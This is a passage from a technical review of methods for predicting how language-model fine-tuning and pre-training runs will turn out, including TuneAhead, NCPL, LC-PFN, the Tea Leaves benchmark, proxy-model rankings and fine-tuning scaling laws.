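| Reference perplexity | Data and target model | 6.58 | 32.8% |
| TuneAhead, static features only | Data and target model | 3.50 | 49.3% |
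| TuneAhead, trial-run features only | Trial run | 3.38 | 55.6% |
| Slope of the loss curve | Trial run | 3.33 | 67.5% |
| ProxyLM | Scores of smaller models | 2.11 | 85.8% |
| TuneAhead, all features | All except smaller models | 1.47 | 95.1% |

Together, the ten trial-run features predicted no better than the slope of the loss curve alone. The large improvement came from combining them with the static features. Averaging two forecasts with unrelated errors of 3.50 and 3.38 points would reduce the error only to about 2.4, so the trees seem to have learned how the two kinds of evidence interact. For example, a slowly falling loss may mean something different when the dataset is already easy for the model than when it is full of unfamiliar text.

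Doubling the trial run to 200 steps raised the share of forecasts within 2 points only from 82.5% to 82.8%, while the average time rose from 7.8 to 12.1 minutes.

In *A Risk Decomposition Framework*, Luo and colleagues argue that the value of a trial run depends on the task. They give a simple form to the part of the uncertainty that shrinks as training proceeds:

V_opt(c) ≈ K c^(−α)

Here c is the number of steps, K sets the size of this part, and α sets how quickly it shrinks. Going from 10 to 100 steps removes 90% of it if α is 1, but only 37% if α is 0.2. They report high values of α for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, where static features are almost enough for a prediction, and low values for the math problems in GSM8K, where the early loss often stays flat for a long time. With very noisy labels, the irreducible term L_int dominates, and neither static features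 nor early loss helps much.

These estimates come from 1,500 repeated runs for each task and trial length, far more than a team could practically do for a single decision. The team would have to use an α estimated on a similar task, and the value could change with the model or the training settings.

### A failed run and its repair

TuneAhead can also show which features drove a forecast. It uses SHAP, a method that splits a forecast into the average forecast plus a contribution from each feature. A feature's contribution is how much the forecast changes when that feature is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the features one by one. Across the whole collection, loss stability and the flatness of the loss around the trial run's endpoint had the most influence, followed by outliers and duplicates.

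Luo and colleagues illustrate this with a run that TuneAhead predicted would score 21.2%, when the average forecast was about 45%. The run scored 20.2%. Its duplicate rate was 0.769, compared with a median of 0.387 for successful runs, and its outlier ratio was 0.809, compared with a median of 0.413. Its loss stability was 0.20, while successful runs usually had values between 0.5 and 0.8.

They lowered the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁵, changed two optimizer settings, and removed near-duplicates and outliers from the data. The score rose to 48.7%. This suggests that the diagnosis was useful, but it is a single case. They also made all the changes at once, so the smaller learning rate alone could have produced most of the gain. The repaired run still fell short of 55%, the threshold Luo and colleagues use for success in their main analysis.

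The reported values are also hard to reconcile with the formulas. The mean squared distance from the average is σ², and if a share q of the examples lies more than 3σ from the average, those examples contribute at least 9qσ² to it. The outlier ratio therefore cannot exceed 1/9, or about 0.11, yet the reported ratio for the failed run is 0.809. Elsewhere, the paper defines σ as the standard deviation of the distances. The ratio can then be near 1, but it no longer identifies unusual examples, because embeddings tend to lie at similar distances from their average. This makes σ small and puts many ordinary examples beyond 3σ.

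Loss stability has a similar problem. Low variance should mean a steady loss, but Luo and colleagues interpret the low value of 0.20 as a sign of instability. Variance also increases when the loss falls, as it should during training. A loss that falls smoothly through 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2 has a variance of 0.08, while one that goes 1.6, 1.7, 1.5, 1.7, 1.5 as the model learns nothing has a variance of 0.008. A low value could therefore mean that the model was barely learning. Luo and colleagues may have rescaled or reversed the features before reporting them. The trees would work equally well either way, since they only split the runs at a threshold, but someone trying to repair a dataset needs to know what a high or low value means.

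### Damaged and intact models

An RMSE of 1.47 points is impressive for scores that vary as much as these do. The errors and R² values of the simpler forecasters imply that the scores have a standard deviation of about 17 points, so always predicting the average would miss by about 17. Much of this variation comes from runs that ended very badly. Luo and colleagues give the share of test runs above several thresholds, and subtracting one from the next gives the distribution:

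| Final MMLU score | Share of test runs |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 56.0% |
| 50–55% | 5.8% |
| 55–60% | 7.9% |
| 60–65% | 11.2% |
| 65–70% | 16.2% |
| Above 70% | 2.9% |

They do not report the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before fine-tuning. According to *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct*, a results page from the makers of vLLM, a program for running language models, the model scores 73.6% when each question comes after five solved examples. Compared with that score, nearly every run in the collection made the model worse, and the repaired run ended about 25 points lower. The failed run's 20.2% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, so part of the damage may be that the tuned model no longer answered in a form the test could score.

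The comparison is uncertain because MMLU scores depend on how the test is run. *Aletheia* (Saket, 2026) reports only 49.0% for Qwen2.5-7B before training, using 200 of the questions. If the untuned model scored that low on Luo and colleagues' test, many of their runs would be improvements, but the distribution of their scores makes this unlikely. Scores become more common towards 70% and very few are higher, as one would expect if the untuned model scored around 70% and fine-tuning rarely improved it. If it had started at 49%, about a fifth of the runs would have had to gain 16 points or more.

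Gains of that size would be surprising with this kind of data. Saket applied ordinary LoRA to ten models with an Alpaca-style dataset and found changes in MMLU between −2.0 and +2.5 points. This is weak evidence, because the test had 200 questions, which gives a sampling error of about 3.5 points, and one 70-billion-parameter model scored below chance both before and after training. Still, it suggests that a short, ordinary LoRA run usually leaves MMLU roughly unchanged, and that TuneAhead's collection contains unusually many damaged models.

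TuneAhead therefore mainly separates damaged models from intact ones, and also estimates how severe the damage will be. This can help a team avoid wasting a run, but it is weaker evidence that TuneAhead can choose among several good datasets. If the scores between 65% and 70% are spread evenly, predicting 67.5% for all of them would give an RMSE of 1.44 points, about the same as TuneAhead's overall error.

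The results at different thresholds show the same weakness. At a threshold of 55%, nearly every run that TuneAhead selected passed. At 70%, it selected 8.8% of the runs. Only 2.9% of all runs passed, and it found 84% of those, so about 28% of its selections were correct. How much such screening reduces compute use also depends on how many bad runs the collection contains. A team whose candidates are mostly sound would learn more from a forecast of how much each run will change the untuned model's score, tested on runs that end close to that score.

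### New datasets and new models

TuneAhead's test runs probably shared data with the runs used to fit it. Luo and colleagues split the runs at random, using 46% to fit the trees and 28% for testing, and describe no step that keeps different versions of one dataset together. The forecaster might be fitted on a run with 10,000 Alpaca examples and then tested on a run with 5,000 examples from the same source. Such overlap is almost certain because the versions come from a limited number of sources. The test shows that TuneAhead can predict the effect of a new variant of familiar data, which is what a team needs when it cleans or resizes a dataset it already uses. For the hospital team, whose clinical records may resemble nothing in the collection, a better test would hold out every version of a source at once.

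The appendices also break down the errors by training settings. The RMSE was highest, at 2.03 points, for the higher learning rate and the smallest batches, a combination that makes each update noisier. The percentages in this breakdown are consistent with 268 test runs, although the paper reports 370, and its learning rates are about ten times those in the description of the experiment, so it is unclear exactly which range of settings the forecaster covers.

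The features also helped predict how the same tuned models would score on other tests. On TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, TuneAhead had an RMSE of 2.17 points, compared with 2.54 for ProxyLM. This is the closest TuneAhead comes to forecasting behaviour, though it is still predicting a multiple-choice score. In a separate set of 450 runs on summarizing chat conversations, the two methods had nearly the same RMSE, at 2.67 for TuneAhead and 2.74 for ProxyLM.

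Luo and colleagues fitted a new forecaster for each of two other models. The RMSE was 5.02 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (400 runs in total) and 3.75 for Qwen2-0.5B (450 runs). ProxyLM did worse on both, at 6.76 and 4.00. Luo and colleagues plausibly attribute the new forecasters' larger errors to the smaller collections of runs. Refitting the original forecaster on 400 runs would show whether that fully explains the errors or whether some models are harder to predict.

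Neither experiment applied a forecaster to a model whose runs it had never seen, and forecasts for such a model may be less reliable. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models after fine-tuning each on the same ten datasets. Two datasets that had similar effects on one model could have unrelated or even opposite effects on another. Models from the same family responded alike, so a laboratory switching to a new model could start with records from another model in the same family. Luo and colleagues recommend adding at least a small set of runs on the new model.

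### Learning from public training logs

Records from many laboratories could make the collection much larger. Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, tried this for pre-training, where two open projects have published thousands of logs. Their method, NCPL, predicts a run's final loss without a trial run, based on its full configuration, including the model's size and shape, the amount of data, the optimizer, the learning rate and the batch size.

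The usual way to predict pre-training loss is a scaling law, a fixed formula with a few fitted constants. Zhang and colleagues compare NCPL with the Chinchilla law:

ℓ(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow. The formula gives the same forecast for every run with the same N and D, even if one used a very poor learning rate.

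NCPL keeps this law as a starting point and learns a correction for the settings. The authors first fit the law to the best run at each combination of N and D. They then fine-tune a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to read the configuration C and predict the residual, the amount by which the actual loss P differs from the law:

y = P − ℓ(N, D)

In one example, a model with 268 million parameters trained on 25 billion tokens has a residual of 0.0235. NCPL estimates this residual and adds it to the law's value to get its forecast.

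The test was stricter than TuneAhead's. The authors grouped runs with the same optimizer, model size and amount of data, and kept each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. They also held out all models above 430 million parameters, to see whether the forecasts would extend to larger runs. The table gives the average absolute error in the loss. The Marin logs vary the optimizer and many other settings, while the StepLaw logs vary mainly the learning rate and batch size:

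| Test runs | Chinchilla law | Boosted trees | NCPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin, familiar model sizes | 0.0566 | 0.0188 | 0.0109 |
| Marin, larger models | 0.0240 | 0.0325 | 0.0168 |
| StepLaw, familiar model sizes | 0.0704 | 0.0095 | 0.0097 |
| StepLaw, larger models | 0.0440 | 0.0246 | 0.0223 |

NCPL beat the fixed law in all four tests. Some of this advantage comes from the comparison itself, because the law describes the best run of each size and was not meant to predict badly tuned ones. Fitting a separate law for each optimizer narrowed the gap on the larger Marin models to 0.0211 for the law against 0.0168 for NCPL.

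Boosted trees matched NCPL on familiar StepLaw sizes but were less accurate than the fixed law on the larger Marin models. A tree predicts the same value for everything beyond the last split it has learned, so it is poorly suited to models larger than any in its records. NCPL depends on the law to make predictions for larger models. When it was trained to predict the loss directly, its error on the larger Marin models rose from 0.0168 to 0.1503, about six times the error of the law alone.

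NCPL can also compare settings before a run begins. Zhang and colleagues used it to pick a learning rate and batch size, and the results were about as good as those from a formula designed for that purpose. It also learned that the Lion optimizer benefits from stronger weight decay (a pull of the parameters towards zero) than the common AdamW optimizer does. For the largest models, its recommended learning rates tended to be too high, perhaps because the small models in its training set use higher rates.

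The authors removed runs that diverged or became unstable, including any that ended more than 0.3 above the best loss for their size, so NCPL never learned to recognize the kind of failure that makes up much of TuneAhead's collection. The logs also cover only two pre-training datasets, which NCPL identifies by their source project, without measuring anything about the text. NCPL could help the hospital team choose settings for pre-training on data like that in the logs, but it can't distinguish between the team's ten clinical datasets.

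## How much do the first steps of a run reveal?

The hospital team could start fine-tuning on all ten datasets, watch the loss for a while and continue only the runs that look promising. This requires predicting where each loss curve will end from how it begins, which is called learning-curve extrapolation. TuneAhead needs past runs to interpret its trial run, but the simplest form of extrapolation uses only the run's own curve.

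### Extending a loss curve

The usual method is to fit a power law to the losses so far:

L(t) = E + A·t^(−α)

Here t is the number of steps, E is the loss the curve would approach with unlimited training, A sets the size of the gap above E, and α sets how quickly that gap closes.

Suppose a run will last 60,000 steps and has completed 12,000 of them. Its loss was 3.196 after 3,000 steps, 3.016 after 6,000 and 2.893 after 12,000. The first doubling of steps lowered the loss by 0.180, and the second lowered it by 0.123, or 0.683 times as much. If the loss follows a power law, each further doubling shrinks the drop by the same factor, and α is 0.55 because 2^(−0.55) = 0.683. All future drops would add up to 0.123 × 0.683/(1 − 0.683) = 0.265, so the loss would level off at E = 2.893 − 0.265 = 2.628. Step 60,000 is five times as far into the run as step 12,000, so the gap between the loss and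 E will shrink from 0.265 to 0.265 × 5^(−0.55) = 0.109. The forecast final loss is 2.628 + 0.109 = 2.737. Real losses are noisy, so a program would fit the curve to many points instead of three.

These numbers come from a formula in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (Tissue, Wang and Wang, 2024), fitted to the pre-training of a 594-million-parameter model. Under that formula, the forecast is exactly right if the learning rate stays constant. But most developers lower the rate during training, following a plan called a learning-rate schedule. Suppose the team keeps the rate constant until step 48,000 and then lowers it steadily to zero. The run now ends at 2.669. The power law predicted a further fall of 0.156, but the actual fall is 0.224, so the forecast misses about 30% of the remaining improvement. A better fit to the first 12,000 steps would not help, because the two runs are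 identical until step 48,000.

Lowering the rate helps because large steps make the parameters swing back and forth around a good solution, and smaller steps let them settle. Tissue and colleagues account for this with one extra term:

L(s) = 2.628 + 0.429·S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411·S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates up to step s. S₂ measures how far the rate has fallen, counting each reduction gradually because the loss keeps responding to it for some time. With the peak rate of 0.0002, the constant schedule gives S₁ = 12 and S₂ = 0. Lowering the rate at the end reduces S₁ to 10.8, which raises the loss by 0.007, but increases S₂ to 0.183, which lowers the loss by 0.075.

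They fitted the four constants to two runs of 20,000 steps, then predicted the loss in runs of 60,000 steps with other learning rate schedules, with an average error of about 0.2%. In *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) fit a more detailed correction to at most three runs. Their formula was accurate enough for them to find a schedule that beat the widely used cosine schedule.

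Both formulas describe pre-training, and Kairong Luo and colleagues explicitly assume that every step uses new text. Fine-tuning often goes through a small dataset several times, and the training loss can drop suddenly at the start of each new epoch because the model has already trained on the examples. A forecast made during the first epoch uses data from before any of these drops. Part of each drop may come from memorization, which would not improve the model's answers to new patients.

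### LC-PFN

Many curves could pass through the same early points, but a fitted power law gives only one forecast. A Bayesian forecast gives a range, because it weights many possible curves by how plausible they were beforehand and how well they match the data. The traditional method, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), samples thousands of candidate curves for every new run. *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduced LC-PFN, a neural network trained to produce such a forecast in one step.

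LC-PFN is a neural network trained on 10 million artificial learning curves, each a random mixture of three formulas, including a power law, with added noise. It was shown the start of each curve and learned to assign probabilities to the later values. Given the start of a real curve, it outputs a range for any later point without having to be fitted to that curve. The best version of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) took over 100 seconds per curve, while LC-PFN took less than 0.1 seconds and made better forecasts on artificial curves.

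Adriaensen and colleagues also used LC-PFN to stop unpromising runs early. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) describes the general rule, which is to discard a run only if the probability that it will end worse than the best known result is at least ρ. With ρ = 0.95, LC-PFN found good models two to six times faster on 45 of 53 tasks. It failed on all three tasks from one image collection, as did simpler stopping rules, probably because those curves have a bend that none of the artificial curves had. LC-PFN also doesn't account for the learning-rate schedule, so it would make the same forecast for both runs in the example above.

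### The Tea Leaves benchmark

A language model can read the schedule, along with everything else developers record about a run. Zhao and colleagues used Tea Leaves, a benchmark of 682 real runs, to test whether this helps prediction. It contains 150 runs each of pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from well-documented projects, and 232 "community" runs that 184 authors had uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Forecasters see the first 20% of a run's curve, its settings, a description and code excerpts. They then predict the loss or reward at eight later points, from 30% of the run to its end, and give a range for each.

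The skill score S compares each forecast with simply repeating the last observed value. For each run r, the error ratio is

ρ(r) = average error of the forecast / average error of repeating the last value

and S is 1 minus the geometric mean of these ratios, with each group of similar runs counting equally. A perfect forecast scores 1, repeating the last value scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

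In one pre-training run, the loss was 6.79 at the 20% mark and fell to 5.14 by the end. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 predicted the eight later values with an average error of 0.045, compared with 1.24 for simply repeating 6.79. Its skill score, S, is one minus the ratio of these errors, or 1 − 0.045/1.24 = 0.96. When the model saw only the loss curve, its average error was 0.58 and its skill was 0.53.

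With a geometric mean, a very good forecast can outweigh a bad one. If the model's error on a second run were twice the error from repeating the last value, the combined skill would still be 1 − √(0.036 × 2) = 0.73. The ordinary average of the two error ratios would be 1.02, slightly worse than repeating the last value.

The table gives the skill of the two strongest language models, LC-PFN, and a version of NCPL that Zhao and colleagues retrained to use the early curve as well as the settings:

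| Forecaster | Pre-training loss | Fine-tuning loss | Both kinds of loss | Reinforcement-learning set | Community runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| LC-PFN | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| NCPL, retrained | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.28 | −0.05 | −0.17 |

On loss curves overall, the best language model scored 0.66 and LC-PFN scored 0.62, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On fine-tuning curves alone, GPT-5.6 Sol has a clearer lead of about 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). Language models also need less of the curve. After only 10% of a run, the two strongest had a skill of 0.51 to 0.54, compared with 0.18 for LC-PFN, measured against repeating the value at the 20% mark.

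More information sometimes made the forecasts worse. Adding the settings, description and code lowered Claude Opus 5's skill on fine-tuning by 0.19, and about three quarters of that loss came from 50 runs that trained for several epochs. When given the number of epochs, the model typically predicted 2.7 times the decline in loss that followed, and most of its explanations mentioned memorization or overfitting. In one ten-epoch run, the loss fell from 0.625 at the 20% mark to 0.526. Claude Opus 5 predicted 0.535 from the curve alone and 0.210 with the full information, while GPT-5.6 Sol's prediction improved from 0.589 to 0.529. Both models correctly predicted that repeating data would lower the training loss, but Claude Opus 5 greatly overestimated the effect.

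The fine-tuning results are also less relevant to the hospital team than they may seem. The runs come from only two projects and differ in learning rate, number of epochs, model size and starting checkpoint. They do not show whether a forecaster can tell a good dataset from a bad one, and the outcome measured is training loss, not the quality of the model's answers.

### Rewards, sparse logs and failing runs

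Reward curves are much noisier than loss curves, so their shape reveals less about where they will end. The best language model scored 0.43 on the reinforcement-learning set, against 0.13 for LC-PFN. About a third of this lead came from reading about the experiment, since Claude Opus 5 scored 0.33 with the curve alone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning but scored −0.15 on reinforcement learning, because it kept predicting that rewards would rise.

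Every method lost most of its skill on the community runs. These runs had been measured far less often, with a median of 7 measurements in each 2% of the run, compared with 59 for the other runs. When Zhao and colleagues removed measurements from the well-documented curves and added similar noise, even the best smooth curve fitted in hindsight became almost as inaccurate as on the community runs. Removing or adding descriptive details made little difference. On the 92 community runs that used reinforcement learning, three of the language models did no better than repeating the last value, but on the 140 supervised and preference-training runs, their errors were 55% to 64% of that baseline's, a skill of roughly 0.4. A team that takes frequent measurements during its own fine-tuning runs could reasonably expect better forecasts.

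No method reliably predicted which runs would fail. Zhao and colleagues matched 100 runs that broke down, for example because reward collapsed or loss jumped and never recovered, with 200 healthy ones. The two strongest language models had an AUROC of 0.73 when the failure was 2% of the planned run away. When it was 10% away, the AUROC was 0.61 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.67 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test that allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, boosted trees caught 41% of the failures and the language models caught between 22% and 36%. A simple threshold caught 51%, but it used the same measurement that had defined many of the failures. If 5 of a laboratory's 100 runs were going to fail, stopping every run the trees flagged would end about two of those and about 19 healthy ones.

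These failures are breakdowns of the training process. A run that teaches a model to flatter patients may have a smooth loss curve, so even a reliable detector of these failures would not predict how the model will behave.

### Forecasting the order of runs

A team choosing among runs needs to know which will end best, and forecasts with a high skill score don't always identify that run. In ten groups of ten fine-tuning runs, continuing the run with the lowest loss at the 20% mark gave essentially the best final loss every time. Choosing by GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts gave slightly worse results, although they predicted the loss curves far better than repeating the last value did. Runs in the same group tend to improve by similar amounts, so their current losses can rank them correctly even when they are poor predictions of the final losses. Across all the fine-tuning groups, no forecaster did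 significantly better than picking the run with the lowest current loss. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts did help for some groups of pre-training runs.

To apply the rule, the hospital team would have to measure every run's loss on the same held-out clinical questions. It could not use training losses directly, because a dataset of short, predictable answers can have a low loss without teaching the model much medicine.

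### Related runs

Complete curves from similar past runs helped more than anything else added to the prompt. Zhao and colleagues built a database of 1,726 runs and, for each test run, retrieved the three with the most similar settings, excluding runs from the same set of experiments. Adding the curves from these three runs to the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves by 39%. Random past runs hardly helped, and neither did a database of only 17 runs, since it rarely contained a close match. Even with the full database, the error more than doubled in over a tenth of cases.

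Almost all of the improvement was on pre-training, where GPT-5.6 Sol's skill rose from 0.67 to 0.85. On fine-tuning it rose only from 0.68 to 0.69. But the retrieved fine-tuning runs did contain useful information. FT-PFN, a relative of LC-PFN that can read several curves together with their settings, improved from 0.62 to 0.87 on fine-tuning when it received the same three runs. (The "FT" stands for freeze-thaw, a method of pausing and resuming runs.) For fine-tuning, a laboratory with good records may therefore do better with a small specialised network than with a large language model.

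Past runs can also serve as training data. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter language model on 8,727 public runs. It scored 0.71 on fine-tuning curves, but on rewards it did worse than repeating the last value. Letting the strongest models run code and search the literature was less useful, changing their skill by at most 0.11.

### Predicting the effect of a change

All the forecasts so far could succeed largely by extending a curve plausibly. Zhao and colleagues designed another experiment to prevent this. They trained 72 small language models for 500 steps each and showed forecasters the first 100 steps. In half of the runs, a code change froze the model's embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, from step 150 onwards. Each of these 36 runs had a counterpart with the same settings and seed but no freeze, so the two differed only after the steps that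 forecasters saw.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly picked the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs when given a description of the change. Without the description, they did no better than choosing the run that was ahead at step 100, which was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that freezing would raise the final loss by 0.098, close to the measured average of 0.116.

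But the change always made the result worse, so a forecaster that assumed every described change was harmful would also have got all 36 pairs right. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained another 72 models. In 18 pairs, they froze the layer at step 150 in one run. In the other 18, they froze it at step 50 in both runs and unfroze it at step 150 in one, which lowered the final loss. GPT-5.6 Sol ordered all 36 of these pairs correctly and Claude Opus 5 ordered 35. Always assuming harm, or always assuming benefit, would be right only half the time.

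The clearest evidence comes from comparing runs that froze the layer at step 150 with runs that unfroze it at that step. The runs that unfroze it were behind at step 100 but finished ahead. Both language models chose the wrong run in all 18 pairs when they saw only the curves, and the right run in all 18 when they also had the descriptions.

Of these tests, this one comes closest to predicting the effect of an intervention. The early curves either look the same or point to the wrong answer, so the forecaster has to work out what the change will do. The hospital team has the same kind of question, since it wants to know how the result will differ if it trains the same model on a different dataset.

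The experiment covers only one kind of change, with effects more than ten times the seed noise. The researchers had to create the beneficial change by removing a handicap, because none of the eight changes they first tried improved the model enough. Smaller effects were harder to predict. When pairs differed in how long the learning rate took to fall at the end, Claude Opus 5 was right about three quarters of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, given only the curves and settings, was right 24% of the time. It predicted that a longer decline would raise the loss by about 0.09, but longer declines lowered the loss by 0.011 on average. All the runs used the same training data, so the experiment did not test whether either model could predict the effect of changing that data.

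## Can a smaller or cheaper model stand in for the target?

Testing a change to the training data takes less compute on a smaller proxy model than on the target. A training run takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, so a model with a tenth of the parameters needs a tenth of the compute on the same data. If its ten datasets are equally large, the hospital team could fine-tune a proxy model of that size on each of them with the same total compute as one full run. It would then fine-tune the target model on the four that ranked highest.

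The proxy model will usually score lower than the target model, but this doesn't matter if the datasets stay in the same order. For each pair of datasets i and j, the team needs

sign(s_i − s_j) = sign(S_i − S_j)

where s is the proxy model's score and S is the target model's. The order can change with scale. Simple explanations might help a small model most, while a larger model already knows what they teach and learns more from difficult cases.

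### How often the order survives

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested small models as stand-ins for a larger one in pre-training. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 text collections, and ranked the collections by the models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. The 150-million-parameter models put about 80% of the 300 pairs of collections in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models. Every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so a 150-million-parameter run took only about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run.

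The compute needed for a useful prediction depended heavily on the test. Rankings on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, were predictable with about 100,000 times less compute than the target run. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only predictions better than guessing came from partly trained versions of the largest model.

Magnusson and colleagues trace part of this difference to two quantities, the seed noise and the spread of scores between datasets. Suppose the true averages of two datasets differ by Δ, and each run adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. One run on each dataset gives the right order with probability

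P = Φ( Δ / (σ√2) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With noise of 2 points, a true difference of 1 point gives the right order 64% of the time, and a difference of 4 points gives it 92% of the time. A proxy model is therefore much better at rejecting bad datasets than at choosing between two good ones.

A more elaborate approach is to train models of several small sizes on each dataset, fit a scaling law, and extrapolate it to the target size. Unlike a ranking at one size, this can predict that one dataset will overtake another. Yet none of the eight versions that Magnusson and colleagues tried led to better decisions than ranking at a single small size with the same compute. The datasets' curves did often cross, but extrapolation adds its own errors, which may cancel the advantage.

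### A lower learning rate for the proxy model

*DataDecide* used the same settings for every dataset at a given model size, but in practice a team adjusts the settings of its final run to the dataset it has chosen. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* examines whether dataset rankings from small models hold up under this adjustment. In one test, a 125-million-parameter model did better when trained on the DCLM web collection than on a version with stricter removal of repetitive text, but a slightly higher learning rate reversed the order.

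A single training step shows how this can happen. With learning rate η, the step changes the loss on held-out text by about

Δℓ ≈ −ηa + ½η²c

Here a measures how well the gradients on the training data and the held-out text align, and c measures how sharply the held-out loss curves in the direction of the step. Suppose dataset A has a = 10 and c = 40,000, while dataset B has a = 8 and c = 10,000. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the second term hardly matters, and A lowers the loss more (by 0.000098 against 0.00008). At 0.0003, B lowers it more (by 0.00195 against 0.0012).

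The proposed remedy is to train the proxy model with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically between 0.00001 and 0.000001. The first term then dominates, and ranking datasets by gradient agreement tends to give a similar order in small and large models. The paper tests this on 23 data recipes that differ in sources, filtering and removal of duplicates, and tunes the target models' settings separately for each one. The rank correlation between three kinds of proxy model and the target, GPT2-Large, was below 0.75 with ordinary learning rates and rose above 0.92 for all three with very low rates. With very low rates, the correlation between a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model rose above 0.95.

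The one-step argument explains why rankings flip, but not why the order at a very low rate should match the order after tuning. In the example, each dataset's best rate is a/c, which lowers the loss by a²/2c. That is 0.00125 for A and 0.0032 for B, so B would win after tuning even though A wins at the low rate. The paper proves a related result for a simple network in which only the last layer learns. If the network is wide enough and the rate low enough, it very probably ranks two datasets as an infinitely wide network would. For real language models, the evidence is the measured agreement across the 23 recipes.

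All of these runs were pre-training runs with a single pass through the data, so the remedy needs a separate test for fine-tuning. A very low learning rate might also barely change a fine-tuned model's answers. If so, the hospital team would have to compare losses on held-out clinical answers instead of accuracy.

### Learning how proxy scores relate to target scores

A laboratory with records of past runs can do more than copy the proxy model's ranking. Anugraha, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *ProxyLM*, fit a formula that predicts the target model's score:

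Ŝ = g( s₁, …, s_N ; Φ(D, D′) ; Ψ(L_s, L_t) )

The first inputs are the scores of N proxy models. Φ here stands for features of the training data D and test data D′, such as size and shared vocabulary. Ψ stands for measures of how much the source and target languages differ. The function g is usually a set of boosted trees, as in TuneAhead.

The forecaster's main tests were on translation, with quality scored from 0 to 100. In tests that held out one language at a time in translation to or from English, adding the proxy scores cut the forecaster's RMSE from 9.2 points to 3.7 for the model M2M100 and from 12.8 to 4.9 for NLLB. On a separate dataset of Indonesian regional languages, its error was about half that of the best method without proxies. The proxies helped less when the test runs closely resembled the past ones, and in one such case they raised the error from 1.1 to 1.6 points.

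Larger proxy models did not always give better forecasts. For two 8-billion-parameter models that classify users' requests, SmolLM with 360 million parameters gave better forecasts than BLOOMZ with 560 million. For NLLB, the most useful single proxy was NLLB before fine-tuning. On held-out languages, predicting from its untuned score gave an error of 5.4 points, compared with 10.3 for the best small model trained on the data. It therefore makes sense to test the untuned target model before training any proxy.

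Anugraha and colleagues report a speedup of up to 37 times, from 7.21 hours for fine-tuning NLLB to 0.19 hours for the smallest proxy. Their most accurate forecasts also used a second fine-tuned proxy, which raises the training time to 1.22 hours and lowers the speedup to about six times. Neither speedup accounts for the past runs of the target model that g needs before it can make forecasts.

### Scaling laws for fine-tuning

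The cheaper stand-in can also be the target model trained on less data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, looked for a law that covers both model size and the amount of fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned models of 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarization and proposed

L(X, D_f) = A / (X^α · D_f^β) + E

X is the model size (or another variable, such as the amount of pre-training data), D_f is the number of fine-tuning examples, and A, E, α and β are constants to fit. Because the two factors multiply, doubling the fine-tuning data always shrinks the part of the loss above E by the same proportion, whatever the model's size. On held-out model and data sizes for one translation task, this law's average error was about 40% lower than that of a law that adds the two factors.

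One study fitted a scaling law to models with up to 8 billion parameters and used it to predict the fine-tuned performance of a 16-billion-parameter model. The predictions were less accurate for English–Chinese translation, especially with LoRA. The paper attributes this to the small number of model sizes in the fit and an unstable pre-training run for the largest model. A scaling law can't predict when a particular large model will perform worse than its size suggests.

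Fine-tuning on little data also breaks the simple power law. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 models on subsets of three datasets, from 200 examples to 1.6 million. The loss fell slowly at first and followed a power law only later. They account for this by treating the model as if it had already seen some of the data during pre-training:

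L(D) = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

D is the number of examples, and D_l represents what the model has already learned. If D_l = 50 and β = 0.5, going from 100 to 400 examples shrinks the gap between the loss and E by 14%, while going from 1 million to 4 million shrinks it by 49%. With D_l = 0, both steps would shrink it by 50%. The new law fitted the results with an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.036 for the older law, which has the same number of constants.

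This slow start makes small trials misleading. When Lin and colleagues ranked models by their loss after training on a small subset, the ranking sometimes correlated negatively with the ranking after training on the full dataset. Their method repeatedly halves the subset until the results no longer lie on the straight part of the curve on logarithmic scales. It then extends that straight part to the full dataset.

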